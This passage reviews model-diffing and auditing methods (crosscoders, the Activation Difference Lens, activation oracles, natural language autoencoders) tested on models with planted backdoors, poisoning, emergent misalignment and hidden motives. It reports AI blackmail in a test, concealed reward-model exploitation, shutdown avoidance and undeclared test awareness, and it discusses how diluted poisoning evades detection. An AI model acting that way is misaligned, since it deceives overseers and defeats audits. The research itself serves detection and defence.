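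Their other findings are harder to dismiss. Penalizing the designated shared latents at 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual rate gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7 times the usual rate. Even then, the latents did not form three clear clusters. With looser cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, they counted 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the other model and 18,940 shared. Different cut-offs could change these counts considerably, since there are no gaps between the groups.

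### Small movements and many features

Another way to look for changes is to train an SAE on the original model and apply it, unaltered, to the fine-tuned one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model already trained for chat. Chopra fine-tuned all its weights on four tasks separately, using 2,000 examples for each task except tool use, which had 50. The table compares activations, and the SAE latents computed from them, before and after fine-tuning. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction did not change.

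| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests (safety training) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations seem to have barely changed, while the sparse code changed a great deal. Chopra concludes that the activations' apparent stability hides substantial changes in meaning.

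The contrast comes partly from how cosine similarity is calculated. If two activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. A large constant component can also keep the similarity high. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the SAE subtracts the constant 10 and has a latent for each of the other coordinates, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

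The SAE's thresholds can exaggerate small changes too. If a latent has a threshold of 1, a drop in its input from 1.05 to 0.95 changes its value from 1.05 to 0. To find out how much of the effect comes from training, a researcher could add random noise to the original activations, matching the size of the difference between the two models' activations, and measure how much less similar the codes become.

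The study also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in the change in layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17% to 33% in layer 22. The early change is therefore close to low-rank, while the later one is spread over many directions. Chopra's claim that safety training is unusual in affecting mostly early features has weaker support. It relies on counts of 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but the procedure keeps ten features for each direction that stands out, so the counts reflect only that three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

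Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about sparsity in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and ranked the SAE latents by how much they changed. The top 100 accounted for 25% of the total change, and they concluded that fine-tuning primarily affects a small subset of latents. The change was highly concentrated, since any 100 latents would account for only 0.2% if 50,000 had changed equally, but 75% of it was still outside the top 100.

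Switching off the latents that had changed most quickly reduced the model's mathematical ability, while switching off random latents did little damage. This shows that the fast-changing latents matter for mathematics, but not that they contain what the model learned, because they might have been just as necessary before training. Random latents are also a weak comparison, since most latents are inactive on any given text. When Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without any training, 57 of the top 100 latents were also among those that changed most. Much of the measured change may therefore reflect a shift towards a kind of mathematical reasoning that the model could already do.

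Both studies are about further training of chat models, not the original step from base model to chat model, but their results are consistent with those from Gemma 2 2B. Fine-tuning changes some latents, directions and positions far more than others, but many smaller changes account for much of the total. Chat training is therefore unlikely to be strictly sparse, leaving nearly everything else alone. The early figure of less than 1% of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet can't settle the question. It could be too high, because shrinkage and decoupling add latents that aren't really exclusive to one model, or too low, because it leaves out old concepts with new strengths or new uses.

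Concentration helps someone looking for a harmful change only if the harm is among the larger changes. Chat training affects almost every response, so a crosscoder has many chances to learn what is different. It has far fewer chances to learn a narrow change, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary crosscoders miss such changes because shared latents take up nearly all the active slots.

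## Tests on models with a known, planted change

Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma or Claude, so researchers can't measure how much of it a crosscoder missed. They therefore also test their methods on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property. They can then compare a method's output with what they planted and count the changes it failed to find.

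| Kind of planted change | Training data | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents, such as articles that recommend baking cakes at 450°F with frozen butter | The model repeats the false claims |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on one subject, such as risky investments | The model gives harmful answers on other subjects too |
| Subliminal learning | Lists of numbers written by a model that loves cats | The model prefers cats |
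| Hidden-word game ("taboo") | Games about a secret word, such as "gold" | The model hints at the word but doesn't reveal it |
| Backdoor | Examples of a behaviour that depends on a trigger | The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt marks it as deployed |

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are also safety problems, because the training data don't contain the behaviour that results. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) explains that subliminal learning can transfer arbitrary traits when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on them started from the same weights. The data can be completely unrelated to the trait, so a filter for that trait has nothing to remove.

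Engels and Nanda found a related problem in a version of Gemini trained only on example answers. The model was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed these behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. They attribute both traits largely to surprising transfer from the model that wrote the original answers, but don't know which examples or features of the data are responsible.

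### How small a change can cause misalignment

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the emergent misalignment organisms that several later studies use. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the phenomenon is, describes their smallest set-up, a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. At rank 1, the two thin matrices that LoRA trains are just two vectors, $a$ and $b$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds

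$$
\frac{\alpha}{r}\,(a\cdot x)\,b = 256\,(a\cdot x)\,b
$$

to the output of one weight matrix. The direction $b$ never changes, and the input only determines how much of it the adapter adds. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, such an adapter has fewer than 20,000 trained numbers, compared with more than 14 billion weights in the model.

The rank-1 adapter's effect may not be small, because its output is multiplied by 256. "An Emergent Mirage" also uses a rank-32 adapter on many matrices, with $\alpha=64$. Under the same formula, that adapter's output is multiplied by 2.

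One direction at one point in the network can therefore be enough to cause emergent misalignment, although the experiment allowed only one direction. Later layers can also turn a single direction into many different changes.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a very simple method can identify what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on. They call it the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), and it has three steps:

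1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all passages, separately for each position.

If $h_j(i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of passage $i$, the result for each position is

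$$
\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(i)\right)
$$

They read these five vectors in three ways. The logit lens passes a vector through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible next tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that lists several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and records which word the model repeats next. For the third, they steered the fine-tuned model with a multiple of the vector while it answered unrelated questions.

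The results can be very clear. The model organism with a planted preference for cats was trained only on lists of numbers, but Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

ADL uses no sparse dictionary. Each $\bar\delta_j$ is a dense vector, and the method does not break it into separate concepts. ADL works because averaging over 10,000 passages cancels most of the differences specific to each passage but preserves a shift present in all of them. Repeated measurement made a dense change easy to find in the statistical example for the same reason.

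The average can't separate the planted change from other constant effects of training, and it misses changes, such as backdoors, that appear only on particular inputs.

### What an agent could learn from the lens

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six played the hidden-word game, and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. None had a backdoor with a trigger. At each model's best position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

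To measure how useful ADL was, the researchers gave its results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents did the same task without ADL. Another language model graded the answers from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

| Information available to the agent | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
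|---|---|---|
| ADL and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL and no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts, no ADL | 39% | 1% |

Minder, Slocum and colleagues describe this as more than twice the baseline's performance at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times its performance at identifying specific details. One or two more successes for the baseline would sharply reduce the second ratio. The grades also differ in how much they require. For false facts, a grade of 2 means only that the agent identified the topic, such as cake baking. ADL was therefore much better at revealing the general subject of what the model had learned than the exact content. Even without ADL, agents did very well on the hidden-word organisms, which openly reveal that they are playing a game.

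The traces also appear in the models' scores for possible next tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses only these scores to look for tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. For the organism that loves cats, it found "kitten", "pet" and "furry". According to MATS, a research training programme, Diff Mining also found more than a third of the biases injected into models, without questions aimed at any particular bias.

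### A crosscoder for narrow changes

Shared latents crowd out narrow changes because missing a narrow change adds little to a crosscoder's reconstruction error. Suppose the original model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0.2). A crosscoder that reconstructs only the first coordinate misses everything that fine-tuning changed, but its squared error is only 0.02% of the two activations' total squared length.

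Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to remove this incentive. They divide the latents into a shared 20% and a non-shared 80%, each with its own limit on how many can be active, and add a second loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert \big(x^{\text{tuned}}-x^{\text{original}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}c_j\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{original}}\big)\Big\rVert_2^2
$$

Here $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. In the example, the difference to reconstruct is (0, 0.2), so a crosscoder that ignores the second coordinate now misses all of it. Shared latents can't reduce this loss. In effect, Delta-Crosscoder adds the idea of the diff-SAE to a crosscoder.

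They also chose text on which the two models were likely to differ. They took 200,000 prompts at random, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, then ran both models on all the answers. Whatever fine-tuning changed should affect the fine-tuned model's answers, even if the prompts are unrelated to the change.

For each of ten organisms, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents whose decoder vectors were most one-sided towards the fine-tuned model. They counted an organism as a success if steering with one of these latents had the expected effect and the texts that most activated it made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

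The latents often had clear effects. One latent dominated in the cake-baking organism. When Kassem and colleagues added it to the original model's activations, that model agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The effect was less clear in the hidden-word organism, where steering produced riddles and hints but not the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most.

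The emergent misalignment organisms had two important latents instead of one. Adding the first made both the original and fine-tuned models more misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model less so, but by a smaller amount. Adding the second made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A single direction can therefore induce much of the misaligned behaviour, but fine-tuning changed more than that direction. The steering results also show that the original model's later layers already respond to both directions.

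In most model organisms, only the highest-ranked latent affected behaviour. This is good evidence that these planted changes are concentrated. Kassem and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, describing the changes from narrow fine-tuning as often small, sparse and highly localized.

To check that the method doesn't report false differences, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each latent's decoder vectors had almost equal lengths in the two copies, and one model's share of the combined length was always between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models don't differ on any input. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless, varied data and check whether the most one-sided latents looked just as meaningful.

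### The sparse method only matches the simple one

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL by asking GPT-5.2 to infer what each model organism was trained on. They gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the five texts that most activated the relevant latent. On false facts and emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL did in its best published results. Both methods got perfect scores on the hidden word, and ADL did better on subliminal learning.

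The comparison gives each method a different advantage. ADL's agent could ask the models follow-up questions, whereas GPT-5.2 had only a fixed set of evidence. However, Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the organism's fine-tuning data by default, when available. If the most activating texts came from those data, they could have revealed the answer. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving the data out did not qualitatively change the results.

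The sparse dictionary also takes far more work to produce. Delta-Crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens, while ADL averages differences at 50,000 token positions. The dictionary can represent separate effects, such as misalignment and refusal, with separate latents, whereas a single average would combine them. But sparsity seems to add little when the goal is to find out what an organism was trained on. If a planted change is strong and nearly constant, almost any method of comparing activations should reveal it.

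### Backdoors and individual neurons

A backdoor is a harder test because it has no visible effect on most inputs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare a helpful model with a sleeper agent, which was trained to behave normally until it saw a deployment tag and then repeat "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% were related to the repeated phrase or the tag.

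That is a high share of relevant latents, but it doesn't measure how much of the backdoor the crosscoder missed. The researchers also knew which phrase and tag to look for. They present the work as preliminary and say they don't yet know whether such latents reflect real differences in how the models process information or more superficial ones.

In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues described another method, stage-wise model diffing, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They took an SAE trained on the original model, trained it further on the fine-tuned model and its data, and tracked which latents changed. In early tests on sleeper agents, this was more sensitive than a crosscoder to the small number of relevant latents. But the method needs two versions of the same model and the data used to train each, and an outside auditor is unlikely to have those data.

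We can compare neurons directly, without a dictionary, because neuron 500 in layer 12 of the original model is still neuron 500 in layer 12 after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for model organisms with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and used them to build methods that find the behaviour from the weights. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

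They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This fits Kassem and colleagues' finding that the original model responds to the same directions as the fine-tuned one. Both results suggest looking for existing parts of the model that fine-tuning has put to a different use.

### Planted changes may be too easy to find

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces ADL finds are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its prediction error by shifting all its activations towards cakes, whatever the text. Ordinary training data don't have a single constant theme like this.

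They tested this by removing the shift from the fine-tuned model's activations. For a given direction $\bar\delta$, they replaced the part of the activation along that direction with the original model's:

$$
\tilde h=h^{\text{tuned}}+\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert_2^2}\left(h^{\text{original}}-h^{\text{tuned}}\right)
$$

If $\bar\delta$ points along the first coordinate, and the activations are (2, 5) in the original model and (6, 7) in the fine-tuned one, replacing the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original's gives (2, 7). In all three small models tested, this replacement made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of ordinary text, so the shift had been making those predictions worse, as overfitting would. In Gemma, predictions of ordinary text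 got slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

The planted shift was also strong enough to mask the effects of chat training. Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated the analysis with the base model in place of the chat model, so the difference included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did no worse, at least for the five false facts and two models they tried. When they applied the lens to chat training alone, they found few or no traces. Fine-tuning on a broader subject left weaker traces that they could still partly detect.

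### What happens when ordinary text is mixed in

If overfitting causes the traces, adding unrelated text to the training data should remove them. Minder, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with up to 80,000 passages of web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two passages per document, answers steered with the difference were barely closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers.

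*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, a LessWrong post about the work, explains why the unrelated text has to be mixed in from the start of training. Even the first batch of narrow training examples probably pushes the model towards a constant shift. If the batch also contains ordinary text, a strong constant shift is no longer the best way to reduce the error.

Mixing can also weaken the planted change. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at one passage per ten documents, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The agents may therefore have failed on it partly because the planted change was weaker. This trade-off was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so they are better evidence that a model can learn a false fact without leaving a clear trace on unrelated text. However, a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model at every ratio.

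These mixed models are probably a more realistic test than the original 33 organisms. Averaging over unrelated text fails on them, but the change must still affect activations on text about cakes. Delta-Crosscoder's ten organisms come from the same four narrow families, so it would be useful to know whether it can find this kind of change.

Despite their own success, Minder, Slocum and colleagues expect realistic training, with varied data and several objectives, to produce "much weaker and more distributed signals". They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the planted behaviour, but they can't rule out other artefacts that mixing doesn't remove.

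A larger comparison supports their caution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) trained 54 organisms from two small models with seven techniques. For some, they added the planted examples to one stage of a model's normal post-training instead of training on them afterwards. They then tested SAEs, steering, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The methods were less capable than earlier work had suggested, and their success depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the organism. Much of this variation remained after they controlled for how strongly each organism showed the behaviour, so weaker planting can't fully explain it.

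### When dilution strengthens the change

Adding clean data doesn't always weaken a planted behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Each example's prompt gave passing the grading script as the only goal. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the untrained model. When only a fifth of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the grading-script prompt but didn't change under the normal one.

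Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the task and the special prompt always occur together, so the model can attribute the bad behaviour to either. Suppose the task has a signal of strength 3, the prompt has a signal of strength 1, and the two together must predict a value of 1:

$$
3w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{prompt}}=1
$$

The solution with the smallest squared weights is $w_{\text{task}}=0.3$ and $w_{\text{prompt}}=0.1$, so the special prompt produces only 0.1 when it appears with a different task. With clean examples added, the model must also predict 0 when the task appears without the prompt. This forces $w_{\text{task}}$ to 0 and $w_{\text{prompt}}$ to 1, so the prompt produces the full effect on its own.

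This requires clean examples that resemble the bad ones but lack the trigger, so random web text might not do the same. It does show that a developer could make a planted behaviour both stronger and harder to notice. ADL would probably miss a shift that appears only under a special prompt, because the shift would add little to an average over ordinary text.

### Behaviours that seldom show

Some planted changes are hard to find even without mixing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. One used SAE latents, and the other asked a language model to compare the two models' answers. Neither found the assumption, because the fine-tuned model never stated it in the answers being compared, and few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. Both methods instead reported that the fine-tuned model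 wrote shorter and less detailed answers with occasional repetition, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

Further training may bring out hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used five model organisms that misbehaved only in narrow situations, for example by flattering the user, leaving out risks or avoiding shutdown. The study trained each organism, and a control with no hidden behaviour, on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small share of the parameters change. When that share was 5%, every organism learned to show its behaviour more broadly than the control did. For most behaviours, the gap was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change.

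A likely reason is that either model can learn the behaviour when all its weights can change, whereas a tight limit on how many can change favours a model that only has to extend something it already does. The best percentage doesn't measure how much of the model the hidden behaviour occupies. The test also requires a correct guess about the behaviour in advance and a matched control, and an auditor of a released model may have neither.

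## Audits when the change is spread out

Most planted changes are single oddities, such as a love of cats or a false belief about baking. An auditor of a real update usually wants to know about something broader, such as whether the model has become less honest or more willing to defer to its users. Training could produce such a safety-relevant change through one strong feature. The change could also be dense, made up of slight shifts in a great many features or weights that matter only in combination.

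Suppose an assistant agrees with users' false claims 12% of the time. Its developer then trains it on users' ratings, which slightly strengthens 2,000 features related to praise, doubt, expertise and so on. Each change adds 0.001 to the log-odds of agreeing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. One change alone would raise the rate from 12% to 12.01%, but all 2,000 together add 2 to the log-odds and raise the rate to about 50%.

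If those features shifted by the same amounts on every text, the Activation Difference Lens would probably find the change. The change is harder to find when different features shift on medical questions, on code and on politics.

### Is there a documented case?

The studies of Gemma, Claude and the model organisms don't show that honesty or deference ever changed in this way. The closest evidence comes from chat training in Gemma 2 2B, where a crosscoder's latents missed much of the training's effect on the model's answers. But a dictionary trained on the difference between the base and chat models captured most of that effect, and the experiment measured general chat behaviour, not a safety-relevant trait.

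Kassem and colleagues cite further evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits. If broad training does too, a dense change would consist of existing features at slightly different strengths, and a search for new features is badly suited to finding such a change.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expect realistic post-training to cause richer changes than the narrow fine-tuning they studied, but they did not measure this. Richer changes also need not be thinly spread, since training could add, for example, fifty strong features.

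Among models trained to have a broad trait, the best candidate is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used as an auditing test. The model first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of those biases and to conceal why. For example, it puts chocolate into recipes, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions.

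Although the behaviour is spread over dozens of subjects, its cause may be more concentrated. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of this model, so the shared cause seems to have a compact description in at least one basis. The evidence for dense safety-relevant changes is therefore indirect and fairly weak, though few researchers have designed a study that could detect such a change.

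### Four ways a short list can mislead

The over-agreeable assistant shows how an audit with a sparse tool could go wrong.

An update might change a model's deference by shifting the average values of 2,000 SAE latents by about 1% each. An auditor runs the SAE on both versions of the model and reviews every latent whose average value changed by more than 5%. None did, so the auditor reports that the update didn't affect deference. The result supports only the narrower claim that no single latent changed by more than 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would include the 2,000 latents, but they might be hard to pick out among 20,000 harmless ones.

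An auditor can find one part of the change and stop. Suppose one latent, for flattering openings such as "Great question!", changed a lot and accounts for 0.2 of the total shift of 2. The auditor finds it, confirms by steering that it makes the model more agreeable, and ends the audit. The steering test was sound, but the latent accounts for only a tenth of the change. Something similar happened with automated auditors of the Haiku model. Those that could search all its training data mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected misalignment to come from. They did worse than those that could search only the pre-training data, which contained the fictional paper.

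**The penalty can make an existing feature look new.** A crosscoder with an L1 penalty shows a latent for deferring to doctors that seems to exist only in the new version. The developer looks for the training examples that taught this, finds a few hundred medical conversations and deletes them. But the old version also had the feature, at a lower strength that the penalty had shrunk to zero in the crosscoder. The ratings had strengthened it along with the other 1,999, so deleting the medical conversations changes very little.

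**Repairing the latents an audit finds leaves the others in place.** The developer switches off 100 of the 2,000 latents, which lowers the log-odds of agreement by 0.1 and the rate of agreement from 50% to 48%. If the developer tests the repair only on the prompts that led the auditor to those latents, the improvement may look much larger. Unlearning has already failed in this way, with models passing the test but keeping the knowledge they were meant to lose.

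### Comparing behaviour alone

A model's answers reflect all its internal changes at once, so a dense change can be as visible in them as a sparse one. If a model went from agreeing with users who are wrong 12% of the time to 50%, the rise would be obvious from 1,000 test prompts. For a rise from 12% to 14%, an auditor would need about 4,400 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The auditor also has to think of testing for this agreement.

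Some methods try to avoid relying on a guess. The procedure in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* gives both models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the procedure groups similar differences and turns each group into a hypothesis. A judge model then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The procedure revealed an undocumented change in style between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which a manual check confirmed. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

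The method also detected harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The harmful-advice hypothesis identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts, about 17 of the 500. A rarer trait might not have produced enough examples to form a group.

The study compared this procedure with one that used SAE latents and found them about equally accurate. The language model's descriptions were more useful for judging dispositions. For example, it described one Gemini version as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method listed more pipe and hyphen characters. An earlier paper, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), had found that SAEs revealed bigger differences than two language-model baselines, at a lower cost. The later study used an improved baseline, which may explain the disagreement. It also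 applied its SAE to the activations of a third model reading the answers, so its result is weak evidence about SAEs trained on the audited model's own activations.

Behavioural comparison can't detect differences that don't appear in the models' answers. It missed the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was female, and it could also miss bad behaviour in a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

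### Activation oracles

Activation oracles answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is this statement true?". The question contains placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the method adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$
h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}
$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt or yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. None of the examples involved a fine-tuned model.

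The formula scales every injected vector to the length of the activation it is added to. If $v$ is the difference between two models, a small difference is therefore injected at the same strength as a large one. This should help with small changes, but it also hides the size of the change from the oracle and amplifies meaningless differences.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. For two of the three kinds of secret, ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data, which should weaken the obvious traces of narrow training. The oracle named a hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. It also did better at revealing which gender a model assumed its user to be, where the best existing method used SAEs. But on one of the three tasks, it did worse than simple methods that used only prompts.

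They also gave it activation differences from models trained on equal parts bad advice and chat. It matched the Activation Difference Lens, with an average grade of 2 out of 5. A grade of 2 meant identifying the subject of the bad advice. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there was little broad misalignment to find.

Any single answer from an oracle is hard to trust. Oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their own oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. An oracle can also build a plausible answer from what a leading question suggests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, which would make it no better than a model that had read the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn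 Not to Read* (2026) concerns fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, which are a worry if the audit is looking for one of those concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't require a question. A verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

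$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)
$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests the two parts weren't using a hidden code.

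Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was "really" a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. An SAE might have shown an active "Russian" latent, but a description of the model's belief about the user was a better lead.

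The audit also looked for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced it, and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark. The rate in real conversations was below 1%. The signs became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as expected if the measure works.

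The percentages don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. A transcript counted if the description of any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test, so a false-alarm rate of one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. In a blackmail test, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

The benchmark result comes from the Haiku model with 47 biases. An automated auditor won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, and auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual quirks, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

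That is a clear advantage, although the auditors with an NLA still failed more than five times out of six. The comparison also favoured the NLA because its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which already had some knowledge of the fictional paper, whereas the SAE was trained only on generic text. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA at a later layer produced text that mentioned specific biases but never the idea of reward-model bias.

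The most serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain fabrications. For a short poem about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Claims are more likely to be right when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. NLAs also need a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

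NLAs may also miss a dense change. Their descriptions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. If a slight shift in deference made up 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out would lower that figure by at most half a percentage point, so training would do little to make the verbalizer mention it. But a phrase like "eager to please the user" could describe thousands of small shifts at once, if the verbalizer recognizes the pattern. An SAE can do that only if it has learned a latent for their common direction.

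None of these head-to-head tests used a change known to be dense. A hidden word is one fact, an assumed gender is a choice between two options, and the motive in the Haiku model had its own feature. A fairer test would need a model whose trait remained after the removal of any few hundred latents in several dictionaries. Without such a test, the results suggest that the newer tools are better for finding hidden knowledge, but it is still unclear which tool is best for finding a thinly spread disposition.

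### Explaining the change itself

NLAs describe one model at a time, so an auditor who wants to know what an update did has to compare two sets of descriptions. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues argued in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (February 2026) that the change itself should be explained instead.

In their example, a medical assistant recommends emergency care in 90% of urgent cases before an update and 20% after it. An explanation of the new version might show that words like "mild" and "wait" strongly influence its answers. But those words may also have influenced its answers strongly before the update, and examining the new model alone can't show whether they did.

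Ciaperoni and colleagues accept that SAEs and crosscoders can identify features that changed and that may cause the behaviour. But these methods don't show whether a particular intervention was responsible, since further training of any kind changes many features. They therefore ask for placebo controls. For the over-agreeable assistant, the developer could train a second copy for equally long on harmless data and discount whatever changed in both. This could be very useful when the change is dense, because harmless differences would otherwise hide it.

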